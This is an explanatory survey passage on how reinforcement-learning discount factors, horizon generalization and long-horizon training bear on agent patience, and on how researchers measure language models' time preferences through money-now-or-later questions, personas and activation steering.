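Most of the agents described so far faced the same kind of task in testing as in training. A deployed robot may get faster electronics, or jobs that last longer than any training episode. Whether it then plans as far ahead as before depends partly on what the discount factor still does after training.

### Where γ is after training

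Some agents search at run time by simulating possible futures, adding up the discounted rewards in each, and taking the first action of the best one. Jiang and colleagues' rock-collecting planner worked this way. Because such an agent still uses γ when it runs, designers can change γ without retraining.

A trained Q-learning agent doesn't multiply by γ when it runs, because γ is already part of its value estimates. If γ was 0.98 in training and a reward of 1 is 20 steps away, an accurate network outputs about 0.67.

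A policy network need not contain γ in any form, although the discount influenced which habits training reinforced.

The robot arm in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) acts five times a second and was trained with a γ of 0.98, so its discount horizon of 50 steps lasts ten seconds. If a similar arm could choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in four seconds, it should wait, because the later reward is 20 steps away and its discounted value is 1.34.

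If the arm instead acts 25 times a second, and each action moves it a fifth as far, the same four seconds take 100 steps. The table shows what happens in this case if nobody changes γ or retrains the networks.

| How the agent chooses | Value it gives the later reward | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches all 100 steps | 0.27 | takes the 1 |
| Searches 10 steps, then uses the old value network | 1.14 | waits |
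| Uses the old value network alone | 1.34 | waits |
| Uses the old policy network | none calculated | waits |

The full search now applies the discount five times as often per second. To restore its old behaviour, the designers would have to raise γ from 0.98 to its fifth root, about 0.996. The value network still outputs 1.34, because its input shows the same scene and doesn't include the length of a step. The ten-step search covers 0.4 seconds in new steps, and the network treats the remaining 3.6 seconds as 18 old steps, so the reward is discounted 28 times. The policy network waits because it learned to wait in this situation.

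This assumes that the networks receive only a single snapshot. Many also receive the last few frames or retain information from earlier steps, and at 25 actions a second, objects move only a fifth as far between frames. Such a network might misjudge speeds and act badly because it was less competent, not because its patience had changed. If the networks continued training at the new rate with γ = 0.98, the estimate would fall towards 0.27, and the arm would learn to take the immediate reward.

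Longer episodes do not necessarily lengthen an agent's horizon. Suppose the arm trained in episodes of 100 steps and now works at the same speed in episodes of 1,000. A full search can now include a reward 500 steps ahead, but at γ = 0.98 that reward has a weight of only 0.00004. With γ = 1, the search's horizon would grow tenfold along with the episode. The value network's estimates can include rewards from beyond step 100 only if the algorithm bootstrapped past the time limit in training.

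On a longer task, a policy network will keep doing what it learned to do in training, and that may be enough. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, and it then hopped for a million steps. However, if a network takes the remaining time as an input and was trained only on values up to 100, its training doesn't determine what it will do when the value is 900.

### From near goals to distant ones

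*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies when training on short tasks prepares an agent for long ones. Its agents are goal-conditioned, which means the experimenter gives the agent a goal, such as a place in a maze, and the policy chooses actions based on the current state and that goal.

They define horizon generalization relative to some distance c. A policy has this property if acting optimally for every start and goal less than c apart implies acting optimally at any distance. In practice this is a matter of degree, so they also use the term for agents that get better at distant goals by training on near ones.

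Their explanation relies on a property called planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether its goal is the final destination or a waypoint that a planner would pick along the way. For example, an agent going from the bedroom to the garden through the kitchen should take the same first steps as if the kitchen were its goal.

The proof works by repeatedly doubling the distance over which the agent takes shortest routes. Suppose a planning-invariant agent takes a shortest route to every goal up to 10 steps away, from every starting point. If its goal is 20 steps away, a shortest route passes through a waypoint halfway, 10 steps away, and the agent takes the same action as it would for that waypoint. This action is a correct first step towards the waypoint, so it is also a correct first step towards the goal. The goal is then 19 steps away, and the same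 argument applies again. The agent therefore takes a shortest route to every goal up to 20 steps away. By the same reasoning, it does so for goals up to 40 steps away, then 80, and after ten doublings, 10,240.

Planning invariance is essential for generalizing to longer tasks, because without it we can construct a policy that is optimal for goals up to any given distance but picks a wrong action for a goal one step further.

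The agent must also be able to reach nearby goals from anywhere. If it has never learned to open a particular door, it will fail on every long route through that door. The theorem covers new combinations of familiar starts and goals, but not states the agent has never encountered.

To get planning invariance, Myers and colleagues use agents that move to reduce a learned distance to the goal. This distance is a quasimetric, which means it must obey the triangle inequality but can be longer in one direction than the other. Under the triangle inequality, the distance from s to g can't be more than the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g. The distance can depend on direction since, for example, climbing a ledge takes longer than dropping off it. Some neural network architectures guarantee the inequality for every input, including pairs of places that never occurred together in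 training.

### How much success survives a doubling

Real agents make mistakes, so their success rate should fall each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η (eta) for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. An agent that always reaches goals at some distance would reach a fraction η of those twice as far away, η² of those four times as far away, and so on.

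They then add up the success rate over all distances to get what they call the "reach". If we measure distance in multiples of the range where the agent always succeeds, the worst case is

reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

Each doubling covers twice the range of distances of the one before, at η times the success rate, so each term is 2η times the previous one. When η is below 1/2, the terms shrink and the sum is 1 + η/(1−2η). When η is 1/2 or above, the terms don't shrink, so the sum and the reach are infinite.

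| η | Success at 2 times the distance | At 8 times | At 1,024 times | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | infinite |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 11% | infinite |

So 1/2 is the critical value for the reach, but an agent with an infinite reach can still fail at nearly every very distant goal. The table also depends on η being the same at every doubling, which needs to be tested experimentally.

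A high η means little if the agent is bad at near goals. In one benchmark, *Tape* (2026), a DQN agent trained on 32-step tasks kept 96% of its success rate at 64 steps, but that rate was only 7.3% at 32 steps and 7.0% at 64.

### What the experiments found

Myers and colleagues first tested agents in a small maze, without neural networks. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal appeared together in any walk. One agent used travel times estimated directly from these recordings. For a second agent, they corrected the estimates by repeatedly checking whether a route through a third place would be shorter. The corrected distances obey the triangle inequality, and the second agent generalized almost perfectly to distant goals.

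They then trained neural networks in the same maze, using methods that learn which states tend to come later in a recording. Networks that compare two internal representations by straight-line distance had an η of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for CMD-1, whose architecture is built on the triangle inequality. Agents that gained less from an added planner generally kept more of their success at longer distances, as the theory predicts. The exception was an agent that acted at random, which is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but was already poor at reaching near goals.

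A harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight motors. The agents trained on goals at most 10 metres away and then had to reach goals further off. Some kept part of their success, but no method generalized perfectly. How much they kept depended on both the learning algorithm and the architecture. CMD-1 also had a higher η than a standard architecture when an ant had to follow a winding corridor, and in a test with a simulated humanoid.

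### Competence at a distance is not patience

In one of the mazes, Myers and colleagues trained networks on ten-step recordings with γ = 0.9 and tested them on goals more than 100 steps away. This discount factor gives a horizon of 10 steps and a weight of about 0.00003 for a reward 100 steps away. An agent that reaches such a goal might seem far more patient than its training discount factor implies.

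It needn't be, because nothing nearer competes with the goal. If a goal is n steps away and outcomes are predictable, the distance these methods aim to learn is

d = n · ln(1/γ)

Each step adds 0.105 to the distance at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. Changing γ multiplies all the distances by the same factor, so the shortest route stays the same.

We could remove the discount from such a network's output after training. If a network trained at γ = 0.98 outputs 0.67, the goal is 20 steps away, and we can apply any other discount to those 20 steps. This doesn't work for a value that adds up several rewards at different delays, because many different timings can give the same total.

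The discount can affect which route the agent takes when travel times are random. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 2 steps half the time and 30 steps otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth more (0.43, compared with 0.35), but at γ = 0.99, the reliable route is worth more (0.90, compared with 0.86). In these methods, training picks goals from later in the same recording, and γ also sets how much later they tend to be.

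None of this measures willingness to wait, because the experimenter chooses the goal. In the two-choice task of Naik and colleagues, an agent with an η of 1 could find its way perfectly to either the reward of 1 or the later reward of 2. We would have to let the agent choose its own goal to learn which reward it prefers. If it chose by multiplying each reward by the discounted value it assigns to reaching that reward, the discount would matter again, and at γ = 0.8 it would take the reward of 1.

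### Larger mazes and real objects

The original experiments didn't show how these methods perform on much longer tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained ants on recordings of paths only four metres long and tested them in a maze that can take 4,000 steps to cross. Their method reached the goal 27.6% of the time, while none of the seven others exceeded 0.5%. One of the seven was CMD, the method that produced the network with an η of 0.8 in the small maze, so a good η in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

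Their method combines a network that obeys the triangle inequality with updates that look ahead by varying numbers of steps. It succeeded 26.5% of the time in a humanoid maze, but never when every update looked only one step ahead. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that value errors build up over long horizons. The network's architecture evidently doesn't prevent that buildup by itself.

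Zheng and colleagues also tested the real robot arm. It learned from recordings in which it handled one object at a time, and then had to put up to four objects in place, one after another. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. Going from one object to two therefore preserved 83% of its success, but going from two to four preserved only 20%. These results don't seem consistent with a constant η, although there were few attempts and doubling the objects isn't exactly doubling the distance. The other three methods they tried never succeeded with four objects.

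Other comparisons give mixed results for methods based on the triangle inequality. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that earlier methods of this kind struggle in noisy environments with complex observations, and propose a fix. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods on data made of short fragments. In a medium-sized ant maze, HIQL, a hierarchical method that picks its own intermediate goals, succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 59% for a quasimetric method. If intermediate goals help that much, agents without them may be far from planning-invariant, although the methods also differ in other ways. HIQL never succeeded in Zheng and colleagues' largest maze.

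The most direct criticism comes from *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025), which Eysenbach also co-authored. The paper's agent moves around a grid, picking up boxes and putting them on targets. In one experiment, it trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid. It was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two familiar moves in a row.

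With one box, DQN did this almost perfectly, but its success rate fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. The agent sometimes carried one box straight towards the final quarter while the others were still behind, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training. The proof's condition that the agent be competent everywhere is therefore hard to meet, because a longer task can lead an agent into situations that short tasks never produce.

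In another experiment, some boxes started on their targets during training, but none did in the test. The agents could solve this version without leaving familiar arrangements, and most of them generalized well. CMD did worse than a similar method without the triangle inequality, and its success dropped more between training and test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that CMD's architecture was unnecessarily complicated for this grid, where every journey takes equally long in both directions. Making the critic network larger improved generalization more than switching between methods that bootstrap and methods that don't.

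### Language-model agents on longer tasks

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that follow the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions they need. According to a summary in labindex's *horizon length*, reinforcement learning on the longer versions was very unstable and often collapsed. Models trained on shorter versions could then do longer ones, which is horizon generalization in the looser sense. Lengthening the tasks again during training eventually led to collapse.

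*h1* (2025) reports better results from lengthening tasks during training. It links simple problems into chains and makes the chains longer in stages, once the model can handle the short ones. The gains extended to harder problems of other kinds.

Training on single problems seems to carry over only partly to longer tasks. In *R-Horizon* (2025), this kind of reinforcement learning improved a model's results on problems from a mathematics contest by 36.6%, but by only 9.1% when the model had to solve two linked problems in one go.

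A longer task can also change what the model sees at each step. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to process tables with software tools. At each step, the model saw all the tables produced so far and two possible instructions, and had to carry out the correct instruction. It learned by imitating correct actions, with no reward or discount.

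Nie and colleagues tested a model trained on four-step tasks. It completed all 20 test tasks of that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Compounding mistakes can't fully explain these failures, because even when they restored the correct state before each decision, the model picked the right instruction only 50% of the time after the fourth step of a sixteen-step task, no better than guessing.

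They then hid the contents of every table except the ones needed for the next step, and the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. Hiding the other tables also gives the model a strong hint about which ones are relevant, so they tried naming the relevant tables while leaving everything visible. The model then completed 7 tasks. When they named the relevant tables and hid the others, it completed 19.

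*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a long task, which needs many steps, from a long context, a large amount of text that the model can take in at once. A longer table task involves more of both, but the amount of text doesn't seem to explain the failures on its own. When Nie and colleagues added eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks, the input became more than four times as long, but the number of completed tasks fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

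An agent can also fail when conditions change but the task length stays the same. Nie and colleagues trained models on sixteen-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden. In each of three training runs, the model completed all 50 test tasks with those tables hidden, but none of the same 50 when it could see every table.

They also found a large drop in a more varied setting. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on short tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, completed 26 of 30 short test runs but only 5 of 30 long ones. The long tasks also differed in kind from the short ones, so length may not have caused the whole difference. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports a larger fall for GPT-5 variants from 2025, from 93% to 7% as tasks in a simulated physical environment became longer. We don't know how long those models' training tasks were, so we can't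 treat the fall as a measure of horizon generalization.

Imitation can also produce something like patience. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained models to work at a command line by copying recordings of a stronger model, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). The model trained on the shortest excerpts tended to give up too early. The 12,000-token model solved the most tasks, while the 16,000-token model tended to keep working longer than necessary. Its successful attempts took 12.7 rounds of commands on average, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token model.

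This training used no discount factor. The models differed in persistence because they had copied different amounts of later work, including how to recover from errors. Someone who saw only the finished models might think the one that gave up early gave less weight to the eventual result.

### Would a time preference survive the change?

The experiments in this section measure whether a trained agent can still complete a task, or reach a goal that someone else has chosen, when conditions change. None of them tests whether the agent's choices between sooner and later rewards stay the same under those changes.

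A test could use an arm like the one in the first example, trained on such choices at five actions a second with γ = 0.98. If training worked well, the arm should wait for a doubled reward when the delay is less than about 34 steps, or 6.9 seconds. The experimenters would then switch it to 25 actions a second and measure the longest delay it accepts. An arm that uses a full search should wait only up to 1.4 seconds, while one that uses frozen value and policy networks should still wait up to 6.9 seconds if the networks recognise the situation.

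The experimenters would also need to check that, at both speeds, the arm still picks the larger of two equally delayed rewards. They could then test delays longer than any in training. A full search would still discount by 2% per step, but a network trained only on shorter delays might make choices that don't fit any value of γ.

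## What time preference do language models have?

Since 2024, researchers have asked language models many questions such as whether they would rather have $100 now or $110 in a year. This is easier than testing a robot arm, for which experimenters have to build the choices and check that the arm has learned what each one leads to. Some models' answers seemed more impatient than people's, while others seemed to accept waiting for no gain. The training discount factor is unlikely to explain this range, since developers usually train language models without a discount.

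### Training without a discount

A language model first learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that follows. This stage involves no reward and no discount factor γ.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes an answer or works through a task with software tools, and often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Events after the episode ends don't affect the reward unless whoever assigns it has tried to predict them.

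The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also describes γ = 1 as common practice when the reward comes on the last token. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that setting γ to 1 avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones. Designers can still reduce noise with λ, the other parameter in the method of Schulman and colleagues.

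At γ = 0.99, a common value in robotics, the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer has a weight of only 0.00004 at the first token. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it impractical to start with a discount and gradually raise γ to 1. The discount would shrink the most important signal, whether the finished answer is correct, and the scale of the rewards would keep changing during training.

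A discount over tokens also has little to do with time in the world. Suppose a user asks whether to take $100 now or $150 in a year, and the model replies with a single token, "now" or "later". The discount reduces the reward for both replies equally. If the model can recommend a forty-year pension plan in fewer tokens than a quick sale, the discount favours the pension plan. In tasks with tools, designers can count each tool call, rather than each token, as a step, but a call that takes three hours then counts the same as one that takes a second.

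### Discounts that make answers shorter

Some researchers do use a discount, mainly to stop models from writing too much. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that reasoning models can produce very long answers even to "What is 2+3?", and suggests that they may need a discount. It also proposes making a single model's discount depend on its instructions, by training it with several discounts that are each paired with an instruction. For example, "Work as quickly as possible" would go with a heavy discount and "Take as much time as needed" with a light one.

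In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub and colleagues tested the effect on mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. They didn't count the final answer's tokens in K, and they didn't discount a separate reward for using the right format. The table compares models trained with and without the discount.

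| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 22% to 43% shorter in these five cases, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. This is partly because Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, kept the one that gave the shortest answers. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make it less accurate.

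Even a light discount can have this effect. Suppose one solution to a problem takes 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 100 tokens and is right 88% of the time. The shorter solution has the higher discounted reward when γ is below about 0.9998. That threshold corresponds to a discount horizon of about 4,450 tokens, more than twenty times the length of the longer solution.

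This looks more like brevity than impatience. Ayoub and colleagues point out that a small penalty for every token would have the same effect as the discount in this setting. A model could shorten its responses to avoid that penalty without being impatient. When they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out the tags that the automatic grader needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

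Discounting can also save steps when each step is a turn of a conversation. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model learned to take fewer turns and came closer to the efficient strategy of halving the range each time.

One result resembles impatience. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used separate discount factors for different rewards. Lowering γ for the correctness reward made the model switch approaches more often and quickly abandon those that didn't seem to lead straight to a correct answer. Accuracy fell when this γ was too low. A low γ worked well for the repetition penalty, however, because it linked the penalty to the tokens that had just caused it.

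A model that abandons a line of reasoning too soon might still choose to wait a year for money. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on mathematics with different discount factors, then offering each copy the same choices between sooner and later outcomes. They would need to control how much each copy reasons before it chooses, because the amount of reasoning can affect the choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made one Qwen3 model favour the present more, but made a larger one more patient.

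### Money now or money later

Early results suggested that language models discounted later money more steeply than people do. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found this in every model it tested, using sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly, so no constant γ describes this model well. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, although they excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

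They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't establish this, because hyperbolic discounting can be steep or shallow. A hyperbolic agent that values money delayed by one month at half its immediate value would value money delayed by 60 months at only 1.6%. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per month would value the same 60-month delay at 55%.

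More recent studies have measured models' discount rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one later. They summarised the answers with the k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repeats, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

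The table converts some of these rates into the amount that would be worth as much in six months as $100 now.

| Who chooses | Fitted rate | Equivalent amount in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human comparison group | k = 0.013 | $337 |
| Qwen3-4B with a "heroin" persona | k = 0.0041 | $175 |
| Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 | $146 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | k = 0.0016 | $129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a user | 11.4% a year | $106 |
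| GPT-5, for a user | 4.9% a year | $102 |

On the questionnaire, every model was several times more patient than the human group. Ross, Kim and Lo had found the reverse two years earlier. Even when given the persona, which copies a group from the original human research, Qwen3-4B discounted only about a third as steeply as ordinary people.

The two methods also give different results. Claude and Gemini required about $29 to wait six months on the questionnaire, but the Claude and Gemini models in *EconEvals* required only about $2 to $6. The studies may have used different versions of these models. *EconEvals* also told the models to choose for someone else and to think through their decision, which may have led them to treat it as an investment question.

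### How stable are the answers?

*EconEvals* found fairly consistent preferences within its own format, and newer models tended to be more consistent. The models could follow an interest rate when the prompt specified one, so their own rates weren't simply the result of bad arithmetic. Giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates.

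Instructions about character affect a model's time preference much more than names do. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices between tiny sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. This method could produce discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95.

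DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini covered almost this whole range when told to be "present-oriented" or "future-oriented". They also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in the role of someone living through a disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect. Most of the other models hardly responded to instructions about time, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

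Some of these answers may not express a preference at all. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever their role, while GPT-4o's answers to the same question were scattered. In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o's answers were reasonably consistent and implied a rate of 6.7%. The format may explain the difference, because Mazyaki and colleagues had the models reply with only a number, while *EconEvals* asked about one choice at a time and let them explain.

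Other answers make little economic sense. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven language models with people in 53 countries, using two discounting parameters. β multiplies the value of any delayed reward, and δ multiplies it again for each period of delay. The language models were mostly at the patient end of the scale, but four had a δ above 1, which taken literally means that a reward becomes more valuable the longer it takes to arrive. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards sadness, and several then did not become more consistent in choosing the later reward as the return for waiting increased.

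Preferences seem less stable when a model makes a series of decisions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used a job-search problem in which a worker can accept an offer or wait for a better one. The lowest wage a worker should accept depends on the discount factor. For example, suppose a job lasts forever, an unemployed worker earns nothing, and each week brings an offer between $0 and $1,000, all amounts equally likely. At γ = 0.5 per week, the worker should accept anything above $268. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is $627, and at γ = 0.99 it is $868.

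We can therefore infer a model's discount factor from its decisions, provided it understands the problem. Cook and colleagues found that the models' decisions were harder to reconcile with any rational strategy than their choices in simple money-sharing games, and that the preferences inferred from these decisions were more fragile than those inferred from the games.

### Where the answers come from

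If models had acquired the γ of 1 used in their reinforcement learning, we might expect them to wait five years for one extra dollar. They usually don't, but this isn't good evidence of impatience. Someone who can earn 5% interest should take $100 now over $102 in a year, even if they care about next year as much as today. The rates in *EconEvals* run from 3.8% to 11.4% and look like ordinary returns on savings and investments, so a perfectly patient adviser could give the same answers.

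Questions about money are therefore a poor way to measure time preference in a model that knows about interest. It would be better to ask about things that nobody can invest, such as a choice between one day of pain relief this year and two days in ten years, and to state that both outcomes are certain.

Human writing is another likely influence, since it contains many examples of people choosing between now and later, as well as financial advice and research on these choices. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that current models reproduce familiar human biases, and ask whether these come from structured preferences inside the model or from matching patterns in text. Some test questions are well known. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, based on an example in a 2002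 review of research on discounting. A model's answer may reflect text about the question, including what people usually answer or what economists think they should answer.

But imitating the average person doesn't explain the rates, since models have been both far less and far more patient than people. Later training probably matters too. In *EconEvals*, the rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. We can't tell which part of the training caused these changes. If raters prefer prudent financial advice, for example, reinforcement learning could make a model's answers more patient whatever γ it uses. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would help separate these causes.

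The effects of personas suggest that a model can produce many time preferences and that the prompt helps select one. Mazyaki and colleagues found that the two models that responded best to instructions about time also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI. Their patience may be a preference of their own, or it may be another role, based on how people describe AI.

Researchers can also change these choices by altering the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. Adding this pattern to the middle layers of the network multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, the model shifted from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy. When they made the intervention too strong, its text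 got worse. So the network represents something about time that affects its choices, although we can't tell from this experiment how training produced it.

### Looking ahead while writing

Language models can also prepare for words they haven't written yet. What a network calculates at each token remains available at later tokens. Training adjusts these calculations together, so an error at the fiftieth token can change what the network learns to calculate at the tenth. Errors at later tokens count in full, as if γ were 1. But the text is fixed during this stage of training, so the network gets no benefit from choosing a word that would make the following ones easier to predict.

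In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider two explanations for signs that language models look ahead. With "pre-caching", the network calculates something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With "breadcrumbs", the calculations that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. To tell these apart, they trained networks "myopically", so that errors at later tokens could not affect earlier calculations. A network that relied on pre-caching should do worse under this training.

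GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seemed to do little pre-caching. Pre-caching was more important in larger models, which Wu, Morris and Levine describe as "planning for the future" in a way that small models can't.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the idea on a newer model, Gemma 2. The researchers trained simple predictors to read tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's internal activity. The features most shaped by pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that help predict the next token. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result shows that pre-caching isn't the main reason such predictors can predict later tokens, though it may still occur.

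More direct evidence of planning comes from poetry. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents possible rhymes internally before it starts the line that will end with one of them. When the researchers suppressed the planned word inside the network, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending. As with the edits to Sokoban plans, the plan affected what the model did.

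How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's activity contains about each later token before the network generates any output. This information was mostly about the next few tokens when models generated sequences from an artificial grammar, but it also included a good deal about tokens further on when they had to find a path. Models trained only to predict the next token showed this too.

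Planning ahead is not the same as being willing to wait. A poet who chooses a rhyme in advance needn't give up a better word now for the sake of the later one. How far ahead a language model plans is also measured in tokens, so a model could plan only a few words ahead while recommending an investment that takes decades to pay off.

### Patience and the ability to finish long tasks

A language model's "time horizon" sometimes refers to the length of the tasks it can complete. That length doesn't measure time preference, and neither did the maze agents' ability to reach distant goals. A model that makes hundreds of tool calls to repair a program could still favour money now over more money later when it advises a user about savings.

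A model can also seem patient without being able to reason well about the future. On the questionnaire, Qwen3-4B discounted much less steeply than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and hardly at all on whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000. The strongest commercial models they tested chose correctly at least 95% of the time, though some smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines.

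Tests of patience should therefore include choices where waiting is a mistake, so that a model can't pass by always picking the larger number. Having models actually wait would also help. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model, placed among other agents, decides minute by minute whether to keep waiting for a reward. The test varies the model's persona and measures how long the model holds out. The minutes exist only in the conversation, but the model has to decide repeatedly whether to wait, which it doesn't have to do when answering a single question about money next year.
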